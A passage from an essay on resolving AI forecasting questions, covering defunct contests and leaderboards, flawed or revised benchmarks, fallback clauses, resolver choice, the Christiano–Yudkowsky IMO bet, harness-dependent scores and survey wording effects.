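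Far more people, 791 in all, answered question 73, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* The middle half of their forecasts ran from 40% to 75%. If the resolver requires a medal, the answer is "no", because no program ever won one, and the community's forecast of 60% gets a Brier score of 0.36. If a test of the same standard is enough, the resolver has to choose an experiment that meets it, and a "yes" would give a score of 0.16. Forecasters who answered before 2019 may have imagined a final at Bletchley Park, but those who answered later had to imagine some other test.

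The uncertainty also affects any question that builds on the silver test. Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) asks how much later AGI will arrive, and its 41 forecasters expected a gap of about 1.3 years. The answer is

$$D = T_{\text{AGI}} - T_{\text{silver}}$$

If nobody can establish when a machine passed the silver test, nobody can calculate $D$, even if everyone agrees on the date of AGI.

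### Reconstructing the silver standard

Question 3479 survived because of the words "of the type", but Metaculus's administrators then had to work out what type of test the prize had used. They consulted transcripts of earlier contests and saw that the chatbots had faced Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles that the question also uses as a separate condition. They concluded that the silver standard meant an adversarial test with judges who were reasonably well informed about the field.

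This adds two requirements to the original words, one about what the judges know and one about how they behave. The second makes the test much harder for a machine because, as *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* points out, an adversarial judge who finds a weak point can direct all her questions at it. The administrators' reading still doesn't specify other details, such as the length of the conversations and the pass mark. The same post notes it is also unclear how much the judges and confederates knew about each other. A judge who had met the confederates could have asked about something only they would remember.

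The administrators' reading affects the best-known claim of a pass, Jones and Bergen's experiment, whose interrogators were psychology undergraduates and people paid to take part in online research. Under the original wording, a resolver could ask whether five minutes is close enough to 25. With the administrators' reading, she would also have to ask what the interrogators knew about AI, and the experiment would probably not qualify.

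The evidence for this reading is weaker than it first appears. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) gives the answers of 11 chatbots to 20 fixed questions, the last three of which were about Winograd schemas. One asked whether the chatbot understood them. Another described a person who left a film to use the toilet "because it was too long", and asked what was too long. However, these questions came from the selection round, in which every chatbot got the same list and nobody could follow up. They show that the organisers knew about Winograd schemas, but are little evidence about the judges in the final. The inference would be stronger if judges in other years had asked such questions themselves.

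Winograd schemas also had little influence on who reached the final. Momo, the only chatbot to solve both puzzles, came eighth.

Other accounts of the contest partly support the administrators. A judge from the 2014 final, writing for Canterbury Christ Church University, recalled that the conversations had no rules and could be about anything from jokes to polar geography. In the comments on *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)*, Robby Garner, who won the contest in 1998 and 1999, complained that the organisers had chosen experts and journalists as judges. He wanted ordinary people, as he believed Turing had intended. "Reasonably well informed" fairly describes a panel of experts and journalists, but a resolver who relied on the 2014 account could have settled on a looser standard.

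Metaculus says that its administrators consider fairness to forecasters before they clarify an open question. A clarification is most appropriate when the question is new, when its criteria conflict, or when it adds detail without substantially changing the meaning. Whether this clarification changed the meaning depends on what a forecaster had assumed about the judges. Forecasters who expected experts could ignore it, but those who expected members of the public had good reason to make their predicted dates years later.

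### Four ways to lose a source

Like the contest, an AI leaderboard can close. Papers with Code was a website that listed the best results on AI benchmarks and the code behind them. Coursera reports that it shut down in July 2025 and that its data is still public. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026) adds that Meta closed the site, and that the old address now leads to a page of popular papers, without leaderboards, on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A resolver can therefore look up old results, but no new ones will appear.

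The closure of a leaderboard is a particular problem for questions about the "state of the art", because someone has to keep track of every new result. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed to forecasts on June 29, 2025, and was due to resolve on August 29. Papers with Code shut down between those dates, and in October the question was still unresolved. The delay may have had another cause, but any question with the same schedule that relied on the site's leaderboards would have lost its source just after forecasters could no longer change their answers.

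The wait can be much longer. Metaculus' question on the WikiText-103 benchmark (2020) is about how well AI predicts text from Wikipedia. It closed in February 2025 but isn't due to resolve until December 2026, so a source would have to last almost two years after the final forecast.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, lost its credibility while its results stayed online. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI published an audit which found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI was not a neutral judge, because its own models competed on the benchmark, but the research organisation Epoch AI reached a similar verdict in September and rated the benchmark "Flawed".

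The audit implies at least 82 faulty problems, which leaves no more than 418 sound ones, or about 84% of the set. Suppose an open question is whether a model will score 90%. The model would have to pass at least 32 problems with faulty tests, which is easier if it has memorised the expected solutions. The question can still resolve "yes" as written, but a "yes" is now weaker evidence that AI can program. A forecaster who reads the audit has to choose between predicting the published score and predicting whether a resolver will reject it.

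On June 12, 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, its benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems. The corrected version has 43 problems, down from 50, and was part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

A change like this can turn an impossible question into an easy one. If the official answers to the seven missing problems were all wrong, a perfect system would have scored 86% on the original version and 100% on the new one. The answer to a question about reaching 90% would have depended on which version the resolver used. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version, or 42 problems out of 43. Anyone who forecast a score in 2025 was predicting results on a different set of problems.

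In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon chart, with a 50% horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time) of at least 16 hours. It said its current tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A question about a 12-hour horizon could resolve "yes" on that figure, but one about a 32-hour horizon couldn't be resolved reliably until METR had longer tasks, however good the models became. Resolving it "no" at the deadline would treat the lack of a measurement as evidence that AI hadn't reached 32 hours.

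METR had also corrected its method in March, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. A horizon of 320 minutes in its January table could have fallen to as little as 256 minutes, so a question with a threshold of 300 minutes might have had different answers in February and April. A question writer can avoid this by saying whether the first or the latest published figure counts. Metaculus allows a question to resolve on early results and then re-resolve if the final results differ.

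### What the remedies cost

If a Metaculus question has no fallback clause and administrators judge its source to be "defunct, obsolete, or inadequate", they try to replace the source with a functional equivalent. They could therefore replace SWE-bench Verified even though it still exists. The question writer can prevent this by stating that the question will resolve as ambiguous if the source disappears, or that it tracks this source regardless of what others publish.

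The choice of remedy can change the forecast even if nobody's beliefs about AI change. Suppose Ruth is asked in 2018 whether a program will win the Loebner silver medal within ten years. She thinks the contest has a 50% chance of surviving that long, and that a program has a 20% chance of winning silver if it does. If the contest closes, she expects it to close before any program wins silver, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that a program will pass a similar test elsewhere.

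| What the criteria say about closure | Ruth's best forecast | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Annul the question | 20% | Only the worlds in which the contest survives will be scored |
| Freeze the result, so that no medal means "no" | 10% | 0.5 × 0.2 |
| Use a similar test | 30% | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 |

If the criteria don't cover closure, Ruth has to guess. Suppose she assumes that the result will be frozen and answers 10%, but after the contest closes the resolver decides to use a similar test. If $p$ is her forecast and $q$ is the chance of "yes" under the criteria the resolver finally uses, her expected Brier score is worse than it needed to be by

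$$(p - q)^2 = (0.1 - 0.4)^2 = 0.09$$

A forecaster can change her answer if the question is still open, but this can help only for the remaining days, because Metaculus scores a forecast for each day it stands. If the resolver changes the test on day 80 of a 100-day question, 80 days of forecasts will be scored against a test nobody knew about at the time.

**Annulment** spares people from being judged on a question they never agreed to answer, but it also erases the scores of those who were doing well. On AI questions, it is likely to hurt forecasters who expected rapid progress the most, because benchmarks often fail when AI outgrows them. If a platform annulled every question whose threshold was beyond the range METR could measure, these forecasters would lose some of their best forecasts. If most forecasters had been too cautious, the platform's record would then make forecasters as a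 whole look better at predicting AI than they were.

**Freezing** the last value takes little effort and leaves little to argue about, but it favours forecasters who expected slow progress. Suppose a leaderboard closed in July 2025 with a top score of 70%, and a question asks for the top score at the end of 2026. A forecaster who said 71% would beat one who said 95%, even if the best system had reached 95% by then. Freezing is fair when the deadline passed before the benchmark closed, or when a result from before the closure was enough to settle the question.

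**Naming a successor** causes forecasters little trouble if the question does so from the start. Choosing one afterwards can be difficult, as Papers with Code shows. Its old address leads to a Hugging Face page without leaderboards. Codesota presents its own site as the "calmer, stricter successor". *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes a third candidate, a revival under the old name that Niels, who works at Hugging Face, launched in May 2026, ten months after the original closed. A stricter site might reject a result that the original would have listed, so two reasonable choices of successor could give different answers. Because the revival took ten months to appear, a clause should also specify how long to wait for a successor.

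**Accepting an equivalent** is more flexible, but someone has to decide what is equivalent. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* relies on the Long Bet, or on "an equivalent test if Longbets no longer exists". If the result is ambiguous, moderators may settle it by consensus or void the market. The fallback applies if Longbets closes, but not if Longbets survives and nobody runs the test. It also includes no criteria for equivalence.

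Question 5121 handles this better. Its criteria, as copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, allow a test that is "sufficiently similar" to the one they describe if Metaculus's administrators consider it well designed, so forecasters at least know whose opinion they have to predict. For its most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to settle the question, and can replace a member who becomes unavailable.

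Replacing the resolver is a sensible precaution, but the replacement's rules may change. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, and a comment on the market asked traders whether it should copy the result of the "AGI When?" market. According to Manifold, the criteria of that market were "still in draft form" and open to changes that would better match the spirit of the question.

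Rewriting the question keeps it open and can keep it interesting, but it is the hardest remedy to justify once many people have answered. A platform can instead void the old question and open a new one with better criteria. The new question starts with no forecasts, and its median can't be compared directly with the old question's, but everyone who answers it has read the same text. A writer can also avoid naming a contest, as Barnett did when he described his own Turing test on Metaculus. No organiser can close a test that is only described in the question, although someone still has to run it.

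### A model fallback clause

Imagine that a question writer in January 2019 wants to ask whether a program will pass the Loebner silver test before January 1, 2027. The last contest took place in September 2018. The writer could add this clause:

> "The silver test" means the final of the 2018 Loebner Prize. The attached copy of its rules applies, whatever changes the organisers make later. The contest counts as closed if its organisers say so, or if 24 months pass without a final under those rules. If it closes, a named university becomes the source, provided it holds a final under those rules within the next 12 months. If it does not, any published test counts if it has at least four judges, puts a human and a machine in every round, tells the judges to identify the machine, and lasts at least 25 minutes per round. A machine passes if at least half of all the judges choose it as the human.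 Three named people decide by majority whether a test meets these conditions, and they may not add conditions. If one of them is unavailable, the other two choose a replacement. If at least one qualifying test takes place between now and the deadline and no machine passes, the question resolves "no". If no qualifying test takes place, the platform annuls the question.

The clause specifies a pinned version with archived rules, a way to tell whether the benchmark has closed, a successor, a decision-maker and a default outcome. The 2019 Swansea exhibition would have been the first case to test it. Mitsuku won there, but the win would not have affected how the question resolved, because the event had no human competitors and so did not follow the archived rules.

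Even without an official announcement, the contest would have counted as closed in September 2020, two months before BBC News called it defunct. The named university would then have had until September 2021 to hold a final, but it probably wouldn't have managed to, since the original organisers had struggled to pay for theirs. In that case, the question would have depended on the published tests.

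Jones and Bergen's experiments wouldn't have qualified, because even the longer one lasted only 15 minutes per game. Segersven and Henttonen's test in Finnish came much closer. Its games were long enough, but the machine failed because only 16 of the 36 judges (44%) chose it as the human.

Under the clause, judges must "choose it as the human," so an undecided judge doesn't count in the machine's favor. If the clause had required the machine to "fool" half the judges, the panel might have had to decide whether an undecided judge had been fooled. Counting the three undecided judges would have raised the machine's share to 53%, which is a pass. The clause doesn't specify whether the test must be in English, so the panel would have to check the attached rules. A careful writer would add a sentence about language.

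Copying the pass mark also causes a problem in this case. A program that each judge has a 30% chance of mistaking for the human would convince at least half of a four-judge panel in 35% of contests, but at least half of a 36-judge panel in only about 1%. The chance for a perfect imitator falls too, from 69% to 57%. The larger test is better at rejecting weak programs, but it isn't equivalent to the original. To keep the odds similar for a perfect imitator, a writer would have to lower the pass mark for large panels.

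The default outcome should depend on what the question is for. If the writer wants to know what AI can do, annulment is reasonable when nobody has run a suitable test. But researchers and companies may be more eager to publicise a pass than a failure. If failed tests stay unpublished, the question will tend to end in "yes" or an annulment, which gives forecasters a reason to state too high a probability. A default of "no" removes that incentive, but the forecast then also reflects the chance that nobody runs the test.

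A question about a benchmark needs more than a pinned version, which can preserve mistakes as well as rules. For FrontierMath, a writer in 2025 could have said that corrections by Epoch would count but new or harder problems would not. The three named people could then have decided whether the version with 43 problems was a correction. For SWE-bench Verified, the writer should say whether the question is about the published score or about programming ability, and name a second benchmark if it is about ability. For METR's time horizons, the question could resolve "yes" if a published lower bound is above the threshold. If the threshold is beyond the range METR can measure at the deadline, the question could stay open for another year in case METR adds longer tasks, and be annulled only as a last resort.

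## Deciding whether the criteria have been met

Even with a good fallback clause, someone has to compare what happened with the question's wording. This is usually quick, but it is harder when the wording and the purpose of the question lead to different answers, or when the wording doesn't cover what happened. AI questions often have these problems because companies build systems that the question's writer didn't anticipate.

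### The text or the writer's intent

The best argument for treating criteria like a contract, as Metaculus does, is that all forecasters can read the text before they answer, but they can't be sure what its writer intended. People also easily misremember an intention once they know the result, and a resolver who may depart from the text can favour one side without noticing.

Metaculus doesn't always read questions literally. It gives the example of a question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. Taken literally, the answer has been "yes" since 1945, but Metaculus uses common sense and assumes that the question is about the next detonation. Another question asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already done so when the question opened, which the author hadn't known, and Metaculus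 resolved the question as ambiguous. Readers of the first question know what the writer meant. The second was less clear, because a forecaster who knew about the existing feature could reasonably have answered 100%, while one who assumed that the author wanted a new feature could have answered much lower.

David Manheim argues for giving intent more weight in *Systematizing Epistemics*. He compares forecasting with accounting, where American standards rely on detailed rules and international standards rely more on general principles, such as good faith and an accurate picture of a company's finances. Rules are predictable and require little trust in the accountant, but people find loopholes, and every new financial product creates more. Principles can handle unforeseen cases but leave more to judgment.

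Manheim's best argument is that forecasters usually want clear rules, because they are scored, while readers, including whoever paid for the question, want to know about the thing that prompted it. In his example, a question is meant to predict how many cases of COVID-19 would occur in the first half of 2020, but forecasters might end up predicting how quickly countries could develop and deploy tests. A resolver could then follow the criteria perfectly and still produce a number that is useless to a hospital planner.

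Manheim therefore proposes that writers state a question's purpose in its text, so that resolvers can consult it when the wording is unclear. Like Metaculus, he would assume by default that a question is about the event itself, not a source's report of it.

A reader objected in the comments that Manheim's own principles call for well-specified criteria and explicit scoring, which means relying on rules again. The reader thought the only real change would be to let the spirit of a question prevail over the letter, and that the resulting uncertainty could easily outweigh the benefit of better rulings. The reader had become much less comfortable with Polymarket after it, in the reader's opinion, changed the criteria of its market on the US election.

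Manheim's reply narrowed the disagreement, and Metaculus could agree to nearly all of it. He accepted that there was no decisive case for letting principles override rules. He thought intent should settle the resolution when the wording is ambiguous, but should not change it when the wording is clear.

They still differ over how to write the question. Manheim's example is whether Democrats will pass a gun bill, H.R. 2280, with 51 votes in the Senate. The wording is clear, but the question would resolve "no" if Congress put the same measures into another bill. He would rather ask about "a bill such as H.R. 2280" and accept some disputes over which bills are similar enough.

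The reader had another objection that is harder to answer. People disagree about what is clear, so a rule that depends on whether the wording is clear will cause disputes of its own. The reader doubted that a flexible approach could work beyond a small group of like-minded people. A play-money market among friends can probably rely on intent, but a market with thousands of strangers and real money probably can't unless the text states that intent.

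### A bet on cultured meat

In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris made a bet about cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. They bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made primarily of a cultured animal product for less than $100.

Something close to this happened on December 19, 2020, when, according to *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, a restaurant in Singapore made the first sale. It charged about $17 for two dishes of chicken nuggets that were roughly 70% cultured meat. The price was low enough, and 70% presumably counts as "primarily". But the restaurant belonged to a private members' club, and by October 2021 it had stopped offering the nuggets because of production delays.

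In the argument that followed, as Gil describes it, "regularly" and "by the end of 2021" could mean that sales had to be continuing as the year ended, or that any earlier period would do. Another candidate was a test kitchen run by the company SuperMeat, but it gave its food away at first, so it was doubtful whether it "sold" anything. Dickens and Shlegeris needed an arbiter, who had to define the terms after most of the facts were known. Gil adds that the arbiter was not certain of the ruling even after making it.

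A similar Metaculus question, *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021?* (2017), caused less trouble. Its headline does not include the word "regularly", and it resolved "yes" on the day of the Singapore sale. Its 679 forecasters had given that outcome a 73% chance. Dickens and Shlegeris presumably wanted "regularly" to rule out publicity stunts, which was sensible, but writing "on at least 30 days in 2021" instead would have saved their arbiter a lot of work.

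### Who makes the ruling

Forecasting platforms have tried several ways of choosing an arbiter whom hundreds or thousands of people will accept, whereas the arbiter of a bet has to satisfy only two.

| Resolver | Example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | Metaculus's administrators | They can treat similar questions alike | They may know little about the subject |
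| The question's author | Many Manifold markets | The author knows what the question was for | The author may have strong views, or a bet on the outcome |
| A named panel | Metaculus's Resolution Councils | Forecasters can study the members' opinions in advance | The members may be unavailable, or may disagree |
| Token holders | Disputed outcomes on Polymarket | No single person decides | Voters may own shares in the market they rule on |

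A question's author can openly rule by personal judgment. If no experiment settles Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, the market resolves to the creator's "subjective credence". For example, if the creator thinks "yes" is 35% likely, each "yes" share pays 35% of its full value. The rule is fair because everyone knows it in advance, but the price may then be a forecast of one person's opinion.

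Polymarket has moved away from relying on a few people to settle ambiguous cases. In 2021, Gil reported that its Markets Integrity Committee had discretion over them. Polymarket now lets people propose an outcome and sends persistent disputes to a vote by holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA. Voters who side with the majority earn a reward, and those who don't lose a little of their stake. As with reciprocal scoring, this scheme encourages honesty only if each voter expects the others to be honest.

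On Augur, a prediction market Gil describes, traders can also insure themselves against a bad question by buying a contract that pays out if the question turns out to be invalid. A high price for this contract is a warning that the wording has a problem, and people who find a flaw can profit by revealing it. In an older version of Augur, scammers could profit by writing invalid questions on purpose.

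### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council

In 2019, Parallel, a small company that worked on forecasting, set out to create a panel especially for AI. Its AI Forecasting Resolution Council was to be a group of researchers with technical expertise who would answer questions that no published result could settle. Parallel had four kinds of question in mind:

- **Counterfactuals:** could someone have built a superhuman player of the board game Othello with the AI of 2020, even if nobody bothered?
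- **Comparisons:** if researchers abandon one benchmark for another, how do results on the two compare?
- **Definitions:** what counts as "hard-coded domain knowledge"?
- **Valuations:** how plausible does a particular research programme seem to experts?

The counterfactual questions are the most attractive because forecasters would no longer have to guess whether anyone would run a test, as they did with Montezuma's Revenge. But the council would have had to estimate the result of an experiment that nobody had run, and AI experts often disagree about such estimates.

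Parallel planned to start with at least five members from different organisations and fields. They would meet roughly once a quarter and decide yes/no questions by majority vote, without having to give reasons. Omitting reasons would have saved time, but forecasters learn much more from a ruling that includes them. The plan implied five to nine hours of work per member for each batch of questions, for a symbolic payment.

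The arrangements got as far as a form for submitting cases. Parallel's *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request* requires submissions to include the exact wording that the council will see, and requires forecasters to know that wording. This is a good rule because it stops a platform from giving the council a slightly different question from the one forecasters answered.

The council seems never to have published a ruling. Parallel intended to add the council's verdicts to the AI Forecasting Dictionary, but Parallel's *Scalable, collaborative resolution standards* (2019) still gives version 0.3.0 as the Dictionary's latest release. The idea has outlasted the council, and *Long list of AI questions* words many of its questions for a "resolution council", which it notes must be willing to make the effort.

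### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky are AI safety researchers who had long disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. They wanted predictions they could score, so they made some about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest it won gold at.

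The creator of a Manifold market on the disagreement worked out suitable stakes in a comment on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Each man would start with 1,000 units of play money, of which Christiano would stake 333 and Yudkowsky 37. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would finish with twice as much as Christiano (1,333 against 667). If none did, Christiano would finish only slightly ahead (1,037 against 963), because both had thought gold unlikely.

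Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Suppose that each man, independently, had an 80% chance of acknowledging a real success and a 5% chance of acknowledging a false one. The market would resolve "yes" for 96% of real successes and about 10% of false ones. If the rule required both men to acknowledge the success, those figures would be 64% and 0.25%.

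The creator revised the question's text while the market was open, adding a note from Christiano that the 2023, 2024 and 2025 contests qualified. In July 2024, the creator also changed "by 2025" in the title to "by the end of 2025". Someone who had read only the old title could have thought the deadline was January 1, 2025, six months before the last qualifying contest.

In early 2025, two traders disagreed about whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 IMO problems. One said it could if the developer confirmed the model had never seen them, because the purpose was to test whether the technical capability existed. The other, who had just bought 10,000 units of "no", pointed to the words "built before the IMO", which excluded any model finished after the 2024 contest. A third trader worried that one of the two judges would say he had been right in spirit but wrong by the letter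 of the bet, which would have left the market with no clear answer.

Christiano then commented that he would judge based only on the 2025 contest and expected Yudkowsky to agree. Christiano had also clarified that formal proofs, written in a computer-checkable language, would count, and a trader reminded people of this on another page of the Manifold market.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that a model had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold at the Olympiad. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, OpenAI described the model as experimental and said it would not release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. Google DeepMind claimed the same score for a version of its Gemini model, whose answers the Olympiad's coordinators had graded.

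A strict reader could still have objected that OpenAI hadn't made its system open source before the first day of the contest, as the IMO Grand Challenge required. The market's description referred to the time limits "etc." of this separate competition for AI systems. But the description also quoted Yudkowsky, who had dismissed the open-source requirement as a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and based his forecast on whether the capability would exist. Manheim recommends stating the purpose of a question in its text, and here that meant a resolver could disregard the "etc." without having to guess what the bet was about.

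The market resolved on December 9, nearly five months after the contest. It presumably resolved "yes", since the results satisfied Christiano's clarifications and a trader who had bet on gold reported a small profit. On that outcome, Christiano's 8% gets a Brier score of about 0.85 and a forecast of 16% gets 0.71, both far worse than a guess of 50% would have scored.

Four other markets were about the same achievement: Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* and *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, and Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*.

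| Market | Distinctive condition | Did OpenAI's result meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on the disagreement | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges the success | Presumably |
| Manifold, one-month limit | Reliable publications report it within a month, and the AI has the same time limits as humans | Apparently |
| Manifold, public models | The public could use the AI before the contest | No |
| Polymarket | The IMO Grand Challenge or a prize called AIMO shows that an AI has won | Not by itself |
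| Kalshi | The Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the firm that funds AIMO, verify it | Not by itself |

Polymarket's criteria first stated the question, whether any AI would get a gold medal, and then named the two competitions as the source for resolving it. In the last recorded trades, "no" cost 99.9 cents. Traders were evidently confident that the source would determine the outcome and that neither competition would declare an AI the winner. Anyone who saw only the headline and the price would have concluded that AI had almost no chance of a result it had already achieved. The market was a busy one, in which 929 traders had traded about $1 million.

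MathArena, a project that evaluates AI on mathematics competitions, independently tested public models and found none close to gold. Some traders who had bet "yes" in the market on public models seem to have argued that better prompting would have been enough. The market's creator replied that a prompt written after the contest could include hints about the solutions. The creator offered to pay "yes" bettors twice what they would have won if someone found a prompting method that got one of those models to gold on the 2025 problems, and the identical method also got gold or near-gold in 2026. The 2026 result would show whether the method contained real mathematical help or just the 2025 answers.

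### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Five markets disagreed about the Olympiad because their criteria differed. A single set of criteria could have produced two answers about GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that humans can solve completely. On September 3, 2026, when OpenAI began to release Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the model.

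The difference came from the harness, the software that manages a model's inputs, memory and actions during a test. The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher score came from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory.

Suppose the question is, "What will GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 be, according to ARC Prize?" It specifies the model, the benchmark and the source, and seems unambiguous. Ruth answers 70% and Omar answers 95%.

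| Harness | Score | Ruth's error | Omar's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.7% | 7.3 points | 32.3 points |
| Provider Adapter | 99.9% | 29.9 points | 4.9 points |

The question's wording doesn't settle which figure to use, because both come from the right source, on the same day and for the same model. Averaging them gives 81.3%, a score that nobody measured. The writer's intent helps only if the writer has explained it. If the aim is to compare companies' models, the Standard harness score is the one to use, since the foundation treats it as the like-for-like figure. On that harness, the best result rose from 30.16%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, to 62.7%. If the aim is to find out what a complete AI system can achieve, there is a good case for the higher figure, since OpenAI's customers can use special software too.

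A yes/no question might happen to avoid the problem. Both scores are above 50%, so a 50% threshold gives the same answer with either score, but a 90% threshold does not. The choice between "a score" and "Astra's score" can also matter. "Will Astra achieve a score of at least 90%?" arguably resolves "yes" because one such score is enough, while "Will Astra's score be at least 90%?" assumes that there is only one score.

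The writer could avoid this by naming the Standard harness. A writer in March, when the best score was about 0.5%, might not have known which harnesses the foundation would use in September. She could still have specified "the figure that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies", or said that the highest verified score counts, whatever software produced it.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

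A statement can be even harder to classify than a score. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." Suppose a market asks whether OpenAI will announce by the end of 2026 that it has achieved AGI.

The market is about what OpenAI says, so whether Astra is AGI doesn't matter. A resolver who follows the text would probably say that Brockman's sentence isn't an announcement, because it doesn't name a system or claim that OpenAI has built AGI, and an era could begin with systems that are only close to it. A resolver who follows intent would need to know what the question's writer wanted to learn. If it was when OpenAI's leaders would start to talk as though AGI had arrived, Brockman's words are good evidence that they have, but one sentence from the company's president is not enough if the writer wanted a formal commitment.

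His words would count differently under other criteria. Metaculus's question 3479 accepts a credible statement by developers, but only if they state that an existing system can meet its four conditions. A welcome to an era is not a claim about Winograd schemas or Montezuma's Revenge, so it wouldn't settle that question.

The "weak AGI" market on Manifold, whose deadline was the end of 2025, required that the achievement be "agreed upon by industry experts" but did not specify how many had to agree. Under the same wording in 2026, Brockman's opinion would presumably count, since he is plainly an industry expert. One trader had refused to bet on that market because such experts are biased, and Brockman, as president of a company that sells AI, is a clear example.

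A writer who wants to ask about an announcement could use something like this:

> The question resolves "yes" if OpenAI states on its website, in the company's name, that a system it has built is artificial general intelligence (AGI) or meets the company's published definition of AGI. Interviews, social media posts by individuals, and statements that AGI is near or that an "AGI era" has begun do not count.

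The last sentence would have been much harder to write before Brockman's remark. A writer in 2025 might have excluded jokes and predictions without thinking to exclude slogans.

### Clarifying after people have committed

When a gap like this appears in an open question, the obvious remedy is to clarify the question. This helps everyone who hasn't answered yet, but it can hurt those who have because it changes the event they were forecasting.

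In the dispute over the 2024 Olympiad problems, suppose Ruth thought a result on old problems would count, so she gave "yes" a 90% chance and bought 100 shares at 80 cents each. If only the 2025 contest counts, she thinks the chance is 70%.

| | Before the clarification | After it |
|---|---|---|
| What Ruth paid | $80 | $80 |
| What she thinks the shares are worth | $90 | $70 |
| Expected profit | $10 | −$10 |

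She has lost $20 in expected value without any news about AI. If the price falls at once, she can't avoid the loss by selling, and traders who hold "no" shares gain what she loses. Christiano's clarification was reasonable and well supported by the text, but it would have caused this kind of loss for anyone who had relied on the looser reading. As a strategy, some traders on Manifold bet on what they think the creator meant, ask for a clarification, and trade again when the creator answers.

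Timing also matters, because a clarification made after the result is known is effectively a ruling. If someone had asked on September 2 which harness counted, the answer would have affected forecasts, but by the next day both scores had been published, so it would have decided who won.

People who notice a flaw in a question may have a reason to keep quiet, because they can wait to see how it resolves and complain only if they lose. Metaculus discourages this by requiring stronger evidence for a complaint about unclear criteria if nobody raised the problem while the question was open.

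The creator of the Manifold market on AI forecasters tried to get traders' consent by posting a proposed sentence that would define the "subjective credence" more exactly, and promising to add it if nobody objected within a week. This is courteous and gives people time to sell, but many traders don't read the comments, so their silence isn't agreement. Those who do object may just be the ones who would lose money.

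Other platforms have put the risk on traders from the start. Gil notes that FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, reserved the right in many of its prediction questions to change the specification at any time. He thinks this can work if traders trust whoever makes the changes and the question had a clear purpose when it opened. He also describes a gentler option, in which the platform closes the flawed question to new forecasts, scores it later under its original text, and opens a corrected one. People who have already answered keep the terms they accepted, but the old question may still resolve in a way nobody finds useful.

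Criteria are easiest to clarify before the question opens. The writer can publish them with rulings on a few imaginary cases, such as an unreleased model winning gold, a new model solving last year's problems, a company's own software raising its score from 60% to almost 100%, or an executive declaring a new era. Forecasters who dislike a ruling can then stay out, or argue with the writer before anyone has a stake in the outcome.

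## Whether a different definition changes the forecast

A forecast should change when a new definition changes what has to happen. Question 5121 requires a robot that can build a model car and question 3479 doesn't, so forecasters can reasonably give them different dates. If two definitions describe nearly the same event but their forecast dates differ by decades, at least one date depends on how the question is worded.

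These cases are hard to tell apart when different people answer different questions in different years, so the best evidence comes from surveys that assigned the wording at random.

### Every task or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues. They wanted to know when machines would outperform people at everything, and they had two ways of asking:

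- **High-level machine intelligence** exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They analysed 1,714 answers to this version.
- **Full automation of labour** exists when it is possible to build machines that do the work of every occupation to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. They analysed 774 answers to this one.

Both versions excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Both also included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so it doesn't matter whether anyone buys the machines.

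Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. They assigned the two versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views about AI, and the 69-year gap must come mainly from the questionnaire.

The gap also runs in the wrong direction. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do all the tasks in every occupation. For any year $t$, the forecasts should therefore satisfy

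$$P(\text{every occupation by } t) \ge P(\text{every task by } t)$$

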